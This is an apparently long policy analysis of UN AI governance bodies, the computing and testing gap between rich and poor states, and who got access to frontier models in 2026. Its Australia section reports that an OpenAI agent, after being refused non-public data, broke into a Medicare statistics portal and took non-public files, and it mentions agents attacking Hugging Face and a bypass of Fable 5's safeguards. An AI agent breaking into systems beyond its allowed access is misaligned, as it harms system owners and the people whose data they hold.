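In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text from 2024, states agreed to set up a universal forum and a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). They are the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

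At the Dialogue, governments, companies, academics and campaign groups discuss subjects such as safety, human rights and help for countries that lack AI capacity. Two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and write a summary. States do not vote or negotiate a declaration. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance.

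The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN agency for digital technologies. No country may have more than two members, so the United States and China can together hold at most four seats, a far smaller share than they have of the industry.

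Each year the panel publishes a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, describes its role in similar words. The AI panel reviews existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to test a model or demand a developer's records. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, but the resolution does not require them to approve the AI panel's report. That should make the AI panel faster and harder to censor, though a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to the report.

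Military AI is outside the mandate of both bodies. This boundary is awkward for frontier AI because an army and a hospital may use the same model.

Nothing that either body produces is binding. The co-chairs' summary is an account by two ambassadors, which other states do not adopt. The common understandings of 2027 would carry more weight because governments would have agreed to them. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the two bodies when it reviews the Compact in September 2027. UN staff support them from existing budgets, and travel money for people from poorer countries depends on donations.

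### From 1,500 submissions to an 18-page summary

Consultations for the first Dialogue began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Both individuals and organisations sent them, so the market trader in the Malawian example could have written in. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the largest share. No developer's consultation has drawn as large a share of its input from these regions.

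About a week before the meeting, the scientific panel released a preliminary report. The panel, co-chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing abilities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel also found that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to the technology. Poorer states can cite that finding when they ask for a say. But the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

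The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. By either count, most of the UN's 193 member states were represented.

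The United States sent only working-level officials to the meeting, which more than 60 ministers attended. Tanner and colleagues record that a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke, mainly about adopting AI and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta are therefore wrong to describe the United States as absent, but they are probably right that it attached little importance to the event.

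The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, lists four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI could do much for development, if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access
- gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop and govern AI
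- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to meet

None of the four concerns who should decide when to train, release or pause a frontier model.

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website has a page for the written submissions, so outsiders can look for signs of their influence, though there are few clear ones. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, but the General Assembly had already scheduled a session for 2027. The meeting's four themes were opportunities, divides between countries, safety, and human rights with human oversight, all of which were on the resolution's list.

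Child protection is a better candidate, since the resolution does not mention children but the summary features them prominently. Even so, contributors were not the only ones raising the issue. G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors in June, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge when he opened the Dialogue.

### Capacity first or safety first

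The ITU reports that only governments put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries get the equipment, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

The ranking is weak evidence that governments misrepresent their publics. The UN's announcement does not separate rich governments from poor ones. The questionnaire let contributors choose up to four themes, so a government that put capacity first may also have chosen safety. The other groups were self-selected, and nobody asked a representative sample of Malawians, who might well have put capacity first too.

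The ranking matters more in the coming negotiations, because only governments will agree the common understandings. Rich states and AI companies can provide training, equipment and cheap access to models without sharing any decision about the next model. Diplomats from a poorer state can present this help at home as a success, and its ministries will probably control the money. Those ministries would gain much less from a right to comment on a developer's safety thresholds. Poorer states could therefore accept a deal that lets their people enjoy AI, and even contribute to it, without participating in the sense of the 1986 Declaration.

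Aneja and Gupta go further and object to the assumption that more access to AI is always good. They think the Dialogue's emphasis on opportunities and capacity obscured who profits from spreading a risky technology. They also found that participants seldom identified the companies and governments responsible for the harms they discussed. This second complaint is hard to answer, because participants who name no one responsible cannot ask anyone to change a decision. Their criticism of the emphasis on capacity is a little severe, since a government without technical staff has to take a developer's word for what a model can do.

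The Dialogue could also consult the public directly. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, urged it to draw on the desire of people across the world to be included in debate about AI. Panels of citizens chosen by lot in a dozen countries, working on the same questions as the diplomats, would show where governments and their publics disagree. The panels would cost more than inviting written submissions, and some governments would not welcome the comparison.

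### Who mentioned human rights

The Group of 77 and China is a coalition of more than 130 developing states that often negotiates jointly at the UN. In EJIL: Talk!, three legal scholars report that the coalition did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement to the Dialogue. A group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building also left out human rights, as did Türkiye and Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

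The division is not strictly between rich and poor states, since Japan is rich and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. A joint statement for so many governments also tends to omit whatever some of them dislike, so some members may support human rights in AI policy even if the statement leaves them out. The omission still disadvantages people in those countries, because a citizen who wants her government to consult her about AI could quote a promise to respect rights but would have little use for a request for more computing power.

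On 3 July, two coalitions of campaigners from the same countries called for an approach to AI led by the global South, with development based on rights and within the planet's ecological limits (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). Like the Group of 77, they wanted to shift power away from rich countries, but they also wanted to hold whoever gained that power to human rights.

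The campaigners wanted capacity-building as well as safety and rights. In its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance asked for money for capacity-building, a way to track that money, and a plan for spending it in each country. Tracking would let citizens see whether the help reached anyone outside the ministry. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum listed safety first among its reasons and cited growing evidence of harm, though it may have been following the order of the questionnaire.

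Campaign groups have no electoral mandate, and neither do some governments in the Group of 77. The co-chairs heard from both the campaign groups and the Group of 77, and included human rights in their summary. Human rights are less certain to remain in the outcome of the 2027 negotiation, because the scholars think states are most likely to make commitments on access to AI and the ability to govern it.

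### Smaller forums and the company they keep

Governments also discuss AI in several smaller forums, some of which have come closer than the Dialogue to decisions about frontier models.

| Forum | States involved | Part played by AI companies | Closest approach to a frontier AI decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, 2026 | 163 delegations | Invited with other non-state participants | General discussion of safety |
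| G7 summit, 2026 | 7 members and the EU, with 5 partner countries in discussions | Executives had a working lunch with leaders | Talks on sharing information about incidents |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy states | Some report voluntarily on how they manage risk | Public reports on company practice |
| Seoul AI summit, 2024 | 27 and the EU signed the ministers' statement | 16 made safety commitments | A promise to set thresholds and hold back models that exceed them |
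| New Delhi AI summit, 2026 | More than 90 signed the declaration | Prominent as exhibitors and speakers | A voluntary text, mainly on access and cooperation |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | 2 | None formally | A channel for AI incidents |

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The promises were voluntary, but they seem to have had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025, in time for the next summit. Companies were to set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. This gave the American government a possible role in setting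 OpenAI's thresholds, but no role to the governments of countries where none of the companies were based, such as Malawi.

The summits have since admitted more countries and moved away from frontier risk. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe how the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the first in the global South, turned to access, national sovereignty and locally useful AI. Both the United States and China signed its declaration. UNCTAD's count of 118 UN members that had joined none of the seven initiatives is now somewhat out of date. Only 75 members had joined any, so at least fifteen or so of the New Delhi signatories must have come from the 118.

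Signing gave those states little control. Hickok and colleagues criticize the declaration for not addressing human rights and for having no way to track whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments. They compare the summits to trade shows and find that campaigners and academics still have little influence on agendas or results. Wider membership was probably not the only reason the summits lost their focus on safety, since India had its own priorities as host and the American government had lost interest in safety summits. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027 and could restore that focus without excluding any of the current participants.

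At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had lunch with the leaders. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions, so a few developing countries could take part, but as guests France had chosen. The OECD, which has more members than the G7, supports the Dialogue's aim of making different countries' rules compatible (OECD, 2026). The OECD's own principles are likely to be the starting point for much of that work, so states that had no part in writing them may end up adapting to them.

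Talks between the United States and China involve the fewest countries of any forum but could matter most, because an agreement between the two could cover nearly every frontier developer. China's foreign ministry said in May 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On 25 September, after another summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Other countries would benefit if an agreement made dangerous releases less likely, but they would have no seat in the talks and so could not use them to ask for anything, such as tests in languages that neither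 government cares about.

Both powers also run groups that other states can join. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. ECNS's *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, cites the 118 absent states as a reason for founding the organization and promises capacity-building. Few African countries signed, and some experts convened by Tanner and colleagues thought the organization was mostly for show. The American counterpart, Pax Silica, had 24 signatories by the summer and focuses on supply chains for chips and minerals. A state can gain equipment or investment from either group, but neither gives it a say in decisions about the leading country's frontier models.

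This variety puts poorer states at a disadvantage. Between mid-June and late July 2026, an official following AI would have needed to attend or monitor meetings in Évian, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai. A large foreign ministry can do that, but a small one has to choose, and may choose a meeting because the organizers pay for travel.

### The call for a greater say

World leaders returned to the subject at the UN in New York in September 2026. A Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), quotes the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, who told the Security Council that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology that others design. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also spoke. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that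 she also objected to receiving standards that her country had not adequately helped to shape.

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the General Assembly's debate, said that the number of delegations raising AI had grown from five to 128 in four years. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's dangers at the debate.

Pakistan's position shows why poorer states do not fit easily into a dispute between safety and speed. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan backed calls to slow the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A pause would protect people in Pakistan from some risks, but it could also delay useful products and preserve the lead of the companies and countries that had already built the strongest models. Those who decide on a pause could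 reduce that conflict by agreeing in advance what others would receive during it, which would require consulting them.

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. Such a convention, like the draft Covenant on the right to development, would do little about frontier AI unless the United States or China joined.

The work since then has been procedural. According to the United Nations, on 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people with no place in the G7, the OECD or most other groups that discuss AI, will help run the negotiation on common understandings.

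The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the first co-chairs' admission that negotiators' views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Diplomats also have to settle how broad the review of the Global Digital Compact will be. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) argues that this procedural choice could determine the UN's role in AI, and that almost nobody is watching it. His argument is persuasive, because a review confined to internet access and training would leave poorer states without a UN process in which to raise frontier AI.

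### What a seat in the Dialogue is worth

Supporters of a universal forum expect it to build norms and coalitions that later shape decisions elsewhere. Several of the experts Tanner and colleagues consulted called Geneva the first genuine opportunity for governments in the global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Soft law has sometimes led to much stronger rules, as Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration did for environmental decisions in Europe. Small states can also find allies at a universal meeting whom they would never meet at a G7 meeting.

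Critics answer that the Dialogue gives poorer states a seat in a forum that makes no decisions about frontier systems. Aneja and Gupta point out that the UN has no authority to turn the talks into enforceable commitments, and that researchers had documented many of the harms under discussion years earlier. Events since July support the critics. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic paused its general releases, and six companies signed the White House Accord, but no public account traces any of these decisions to the Geneva talks.

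On the evidence so far, the critics are right that the Dialogue has had little influence, but it has met only once and has had little time to gain any. In the supporters' historical examples, those who accepted the commitments could also carry them out. European governments could apply Principle 10 to their own planning decisions, and the companies that accepted thresholds at Seoul would set those thresholds themselves. The Dialogue lacks this advantage because most of the states that want more say over frontier AI have no frontier developer to regulate.

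The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that the Dialogue's inclusiveness gives it legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement harder. If every government must accept the common understandings, the United States or China could remove any sentence that gave outsiders a role in a developer's decisions. The text would then be most likely to cover training, access and child safety, which burden developers less.

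In May 2027, a poorer state could still propose one specific sentence for the agreed text, for example that frontier developers should publish draft safety thresholds and answer comments from abroad. Even if the proposal failed, the governments that objected would be on record. If it were adopted, a campaigner in Blantyre could quote the sentence to a Californian company, which would find it hard to dismiss a text its own government had accepted.

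States that could not get that sentence adopted could still act without unanimity. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue help governments with practical tools, such as procurement standards for the AI that public bodies buy. If thirty governments met in New York and agreed to buy only models whose makers had answered foreign comments, they would be a much larger customer than Malawi alone. The agreement would work only if they could check the answers and did not abandon it for a discount.

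## How the gap in AI capability between states limits participation

If governments bought only from developers who answered foreign comments, they would need officials who could judge the answers. Few poorer states employ such officials. This shortage is part of the capability gap, the difference between states in computing power, skilled people, models and the ability to test them. A government with a right to be consulted can still have little useful to say about a model it cannot examine.

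### How large the gap is

Computing power is the easiest part of the gap to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. All other countries, including Germany, Japan and France, had about a tenth. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of their data centres are abroad, but hosting one does not let a government decide what the owner runs in it.

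Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued, a poorer state that doubled its own capacity every year would still lose more than three-quarters of its share of the world total in three years.

The developers are just as concentrated. Stanford HAI counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, although press reports on its index in April gave 50 and 30. The two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to Poleg, who uses Epoch AI's data up to August 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that private investment in AI in 2025 reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. China's government also spends heavily on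 AI, so the private figure understates the country's total spending.

Skilled people tend to move to where the pay is better. A study cited in ASPI's *US states sue TP-Link over its China ties* (2026), a digest from an Australian think tank, found that Chinese AI researchers leaving for America in 2025 outnumbered those moving the other way by 30 to one. If China struggles to attract researchers, a ministry in Malawi that pays civil service salaries will find it hard to keep anyone who can evaluate a model.

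Far more countries use AI than build it. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND Corporation study (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), tracks visits from 135 countries to language model websites. American models received about 93 per cent of the visits in August 2025. Visits are counted by the model's country of origin, so a Malawian student who opens ChatGPT adds to the American share. The figure leaves out people who run downloaded models on their own machines, so it probably understates the use of Chinese models.

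Chinese services raised their share of visits from 3 to 13 per cent in two months around the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. They must have lost part of that gain by August, when all non-American services together had about 7 per cent. They did best in developing countries and countries with close ties to China, and took more than a fifth of visits in 11 countries.

Few governments have a public body that can test frontier models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya was the only poorer state among them. India announced an institute soon afterwards. An institute also needs developers to give it access to their models, and in 2026 that access became harder to get, even for rich countries.

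### Who obtained the strongest models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company considered a general release too risky. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks.

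Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere asked for access or at least a briefing. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, citing the *Financial Times*, names 14 of the countries:

- Australia, Canada and New Zealand
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
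- India, Japan and South Korea

India is the only poorer state on this list, which is incomplete, and no African or Latin American country appears on it.

Anthropic chose organisations where a software breach would cause catastrophic damage. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a defensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours the largest institutions. Malawi has a little over 20 million people, so an attack on a purely Malawian institution could not affect that many. Malawians may still benefit indirectly, because the new members included SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments.

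Access then changed several times in five months, mostly because of decisions in Washington.

| When in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, mostly American |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, in over 15 countries |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, after a US order barred all foreign nationals |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 American organisations |
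| About the start of July | Fable 5 | All Claude users again |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | American organisations only; the UK's testing institute did not receive it |
| October | Latest American models | The UK institute could test them again |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for public use. The US government's order of 12 June covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Techzine reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Glasswing and then learned that it could not.

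The American government lifted most of the restrictions after about three weeks. In return, Anthropic added safeguards and offered officials more early access to its models (IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*). The Trump administration and the company settled this between themselves, although the order had cut off users worldwide.

### Four ways the gap weakens participation

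Without its own testers, a government cannot settle a dispute about how dangerous a model is. In June, American officials thought a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards was a threat to national security. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Foreign governments had good reason to care who was right, but most lacked both the evidence and the staff to judge.

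Even skilled testers need access to the models. The UK's AI Security Institute is the world's best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time a developer had withheld a major model before launch (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before sharing them with Britain. A US official explained to Politico that these were "American companies", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The White House reversed the policy in October after the British AI minister lobbied against it (LBC's *White House reinstates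 UK access to new AI models for safety tests*), but Malawi's ministers would have had much less to bargain with.

Poorer states also struggle to staff negotiations. At the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, for example, the chair declared the main decision adopted while the small island states were still in another room agreeing on their response to it. Their lead negotiator, Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, objected when they came in. Delegates gave her a long ovation, but the decision stood.

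The May 2027 negotiation on AI will be in New York, where nearly every UN member already has diplomats, so a small state can attend at little cost. But its diplomat may also have to cover peacekeeping and the UN budget that week. If a larger state proposes replacing "thresholds" with "practices" in a sentence about developers, she will need someone at home who can quickly tell her what would be lost.

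A poorer state also has little it can withhold from a developer. In August 2023 Meta stopped showing news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law, even though Canada is a rich country of about 40 million people. A developer would find it easier to leave Malawi, where, as in the earlier example, it would lose almost nothing by refusing. Many people in poorer countries use the free versions of chatbots, so a state that blocked one would deprive its citizens of a useful tool and might even save the developer money.

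Finally, a government may depend on the company it wants to criticise. The June order showed how quickly a country can lose a supplier, even when the supplier does not want to leave. South Korea is trying to reduce that risk. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fear of losing access to foreign models has sped up the country's plan to build its own model for defending critical infrastructure. According to ASPI, the government proposes to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a frontier model project in 2027. That is about a quarter of Malawi's annual GDP.

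Security is another source of dependence, because developers now sell or donate protection against the kinds of attack that their models make easier. Mint's editorial *Futile to resist?* warns that customers who accept these subsidised defences may find it costly to switch supplier later. A ministry that relied on OpenAI to protect its payment system would hesitate to denounce the company at the UN. This effect is hard to document, since a government that kept quiet to protect its access would not say so.

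### What Australia got from OpenAI

Australia has no frontier developer, but it is rich, has a signals intelligence agency and opened an AI Safety Institute early in 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to reconstruct how Australia dealt with a breach by one of OpenAI's agents.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency, which runs Medicare, saw the message a day and a half later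 and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and complained about the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Sam Altman declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

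| Step | In Australia | In a poorer state |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | OpenAI found the breach; the government had missed it | Probably the same |
| Notice | An email 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach | The same email, if somebody reads the inbox |
| Checking the account | Security testers confirmed the flaw, and staff reviewed the logs with help from the intelligence agency | Outside help, or trust in OpenAI |
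| Public answers | A senior executive flew in and apologised | Possibly a written reply or a video call |
| Better practice | OpenAI promised to notify victims at once | The same promise, if OpenAI applies it everywhere |
| A legal duty | The government plans a law on reporting incidents | A similar law that would be hard to enforce |

The early steps required little capability. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and any government with a working contact address could receive such a message. Checking the company's account takes more capability. Malawi has a national computer emergency team, but Australia had several specialist teams working on one old statistics portal for more than a week.

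Wealth and politics mattered more for the hearing. Australia is a valuable market, and its government wants American AI companies to invest there, so OpenAI had reason to repair the relationship. Malawi's parliament could send the same invitation, but it could not compel Kwon to attend, just as Australia could not compel Altman.

Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood what had happened. When an agent later breached a New South Wales government system, the company reported it within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). That was faster than the earlier 29 days, but Australian pressure was probably not the only cause, since OpenAI was also under scrutiny at home for its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face. If the new practice applies everywhere, poorer states benefit without having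 had to bargain for it.

Because a promise can lapse, Australia wants a law that makes reporting rogue agents a duty. In early October the government hoped to introduce it before the end of the year, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026), but by late November Information Age expected the legislation in 2027. Malawi could copy the law but would have trouble fining a company with no assets in the country. An American law would help Malawians more if it required developers to tell every victim, including those abroad. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for a global rule of this kind (ASPI's *Early Edition*, 2026).

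The Australian public learned much of this story because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents. They showed that the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute first heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and that a Services Australia official had wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A capable government can still leave its citizens uninformed, and forcing it to release its emails takes no AI expertise. Malawi has an access to information law that journalists there could use in the same way.

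### Influence without capability

Small island states are the best evidence that weak countries can influence strong ones. They produce less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and have little money or military power. In 1990 they formed an alliance, which now has 39 members. In 1994 it proposed the first draft of what became the Kyoto Protocol, asking rich countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth by 2005. Rich countries accepted much less. But in the Paris Agreement of 2015 the islands and their allies won a commitment to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, although many larger states had preferred to mention only 2 degrees.

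Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, led a campaign to have the International Court of Justice advise on states' climate obligations. In July 2025 the court issued a non-binding opinion that states have legal obligations to protect the climate and may owe reparations if they break them. By then, 2024 had already become the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial average. Island states changed what governments promised and what courts may say about those promises much more than they changed emissions.

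The methods that small island states used in climate negotiations would partly work for AI. The islands voted as a bloc, got free advice from lawyers in London, and relied on scientific reports that they could not have produced themselves. But climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, while much of the evidence about an unreleased model is on its developer's computers. The islands also negotiated within a treaty that the largest emitters had joined, and poorer states have no comparable treaty on frontier AI.

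Control of minerals seems to give a state more leverage. In October 2025 China announced tighter export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States suspended one of its own new export restrictions, and China postponed most of the controls. China could apply this pressure because it refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and is able to wait.

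The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than two-thirds of the world's cobalt. It stopped exporting cobalt in February 2025 and later introduced quotas, and the price more than doubled. But foreign companies own most of the big mines, the state needs the revenue, and most cobalt goes into batteries rather than AI chips. Congo's government has also had more urgent uses for its bargaining power, such as seeking American help to end the war in the country's east. It would be a lot to ask any government to use that power to gain a say over AI safety thresholds instead.

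Data offers leverage in narrower cases. In 2023 Kenya suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Altman that paid people for scans of their irises, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data. Kenya had leverage because it could stop the project's developers from collecting more of the data they wanted. Frontier developers take most of their text from the public internet, where no single state can withhold much. Recordings of Chichewa are scarcer, so a Malawian university with a good collection could ask for safety tests in the language as a condition of sharing the recordings.

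A large market helps too, and India's size probably explains why its institutions obtained Mythos when those of most poorer states did not. Smaller countries would have to act together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from past cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. The same should hold for poorer states, though a coalition has to agree on what it wants, and the island states in Dubai lost their chance to object while they were still agreeing on their position.

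Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come closest to removing the gap. The best of them trail the strongest closed models by months rather than years, and no foreign government can switch off a copy that Malawi already has. A local university could test one in Chichewa without the developer's permission. In *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, Chan argues that price, local languages and reliable supply matter more to that region than having the best model.

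A government still needs hardware to run an open model. In October the French company Mistral announced one with a trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a government would need at least 13 chips just to load the model. Smaller models are much cheaper to run but less capable.

Open weights make a state less dependent on one supplier but give it no say in what that supplier builds. A developer in Paris or Hangzhou has already chosen the training data, the safeguards and the release date. Open weights might even leave a market trader in Blantyre worse off, since a fraudster could download the same model and remove its safeguards.

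### Shared computing, pooled testing and funded delegations

Governments and donors most often offer computing power. By late 2025, India's national programme had made about 38,000 chips available to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. This is a serious effort, but those chips are only roughly 0.2 per cent of the world total that Stanford HAI reports. A fund that gave several African states the same amount would help local companies and universities, but it would not let them train a frontier model. If an American cloud company owned the machines, the US government could also still restrict their use.

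Governments would do more for participation by spending the same money on testing, which needs far less computing power than training. The international network of institutes has shown how countries can share the work. In 2025 it published a joint test of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. A regional institute for southern Africa could add Chichewa at modest cost. If it found weaker safeguards in Chichewa, the trader's government could take a specific fault to the developer instead of a general worry.

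Pooled testing shares the British institute's weakness. Anyone can test an open model after its release, but testing a closed one before release requires the developer's consent and, for American models, probably the US government's. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it was finalising an agreement to let the country's AI Safety Institute test its models. A regional institute would be more likely to get such an agreement than a dozen small ones, because the developer would have to vet only one team's security.

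Paying for poorer states to send delegates is the cheapest remedy. The UN climate negotiations have a trust fund that pays for a few delegates from each eligible country, and a charity gives poorer delegations free legal advice during the talks. Doing both for AI would cost a small fraction of the price of a data centre. Travel support for the UN's AI meetings also relies on voluntary contributions, so it could end if a few donors lost interest. Paying for the same two experts over several years would be better than paying for a new pair each time, because much of a negotiator's value comes from knowing the earlier drafts and the other delegates.

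Of these remedies, testing and delegations come closest to participation because they help a state argue its case. The expansion of Project Glasswing is a useful test of whether access also brings a say in decisions. Foreign banks and regulators asked to join, and Anthropic admitted some of them. Anthropic says that conversations with industry and governments informed the expansion, so the banks and regulators may have influenced a decision about restricting a model. But Anthropic set the criteria and chose the members, and nothing suggests that any member gained a part in deciding what the next model would be able to do.

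Access to a model before release is more useful than access after it. The UK institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, when Anthropic could still fix what the testers found. Poorer states that can obtain only one kind of access should ask for access before release, even though it would not give their citizens a new product.

### Frontier risks and nearer needs

Most Malawians have no electricity at home, and the government has too few doctors, teachers and engineers. An official who spends a month on safety thresholds in California has less time for rural clinics. People who put nearer needs first can add that the month would probably achieve nothing, because poorer states have little influence over frontier developers. Chan's argument about South-east Asia has similar practical force. A cheap model that works in Vietnamese may do more good there than a seat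 in a discussion about a model that few Vietnamese will use.

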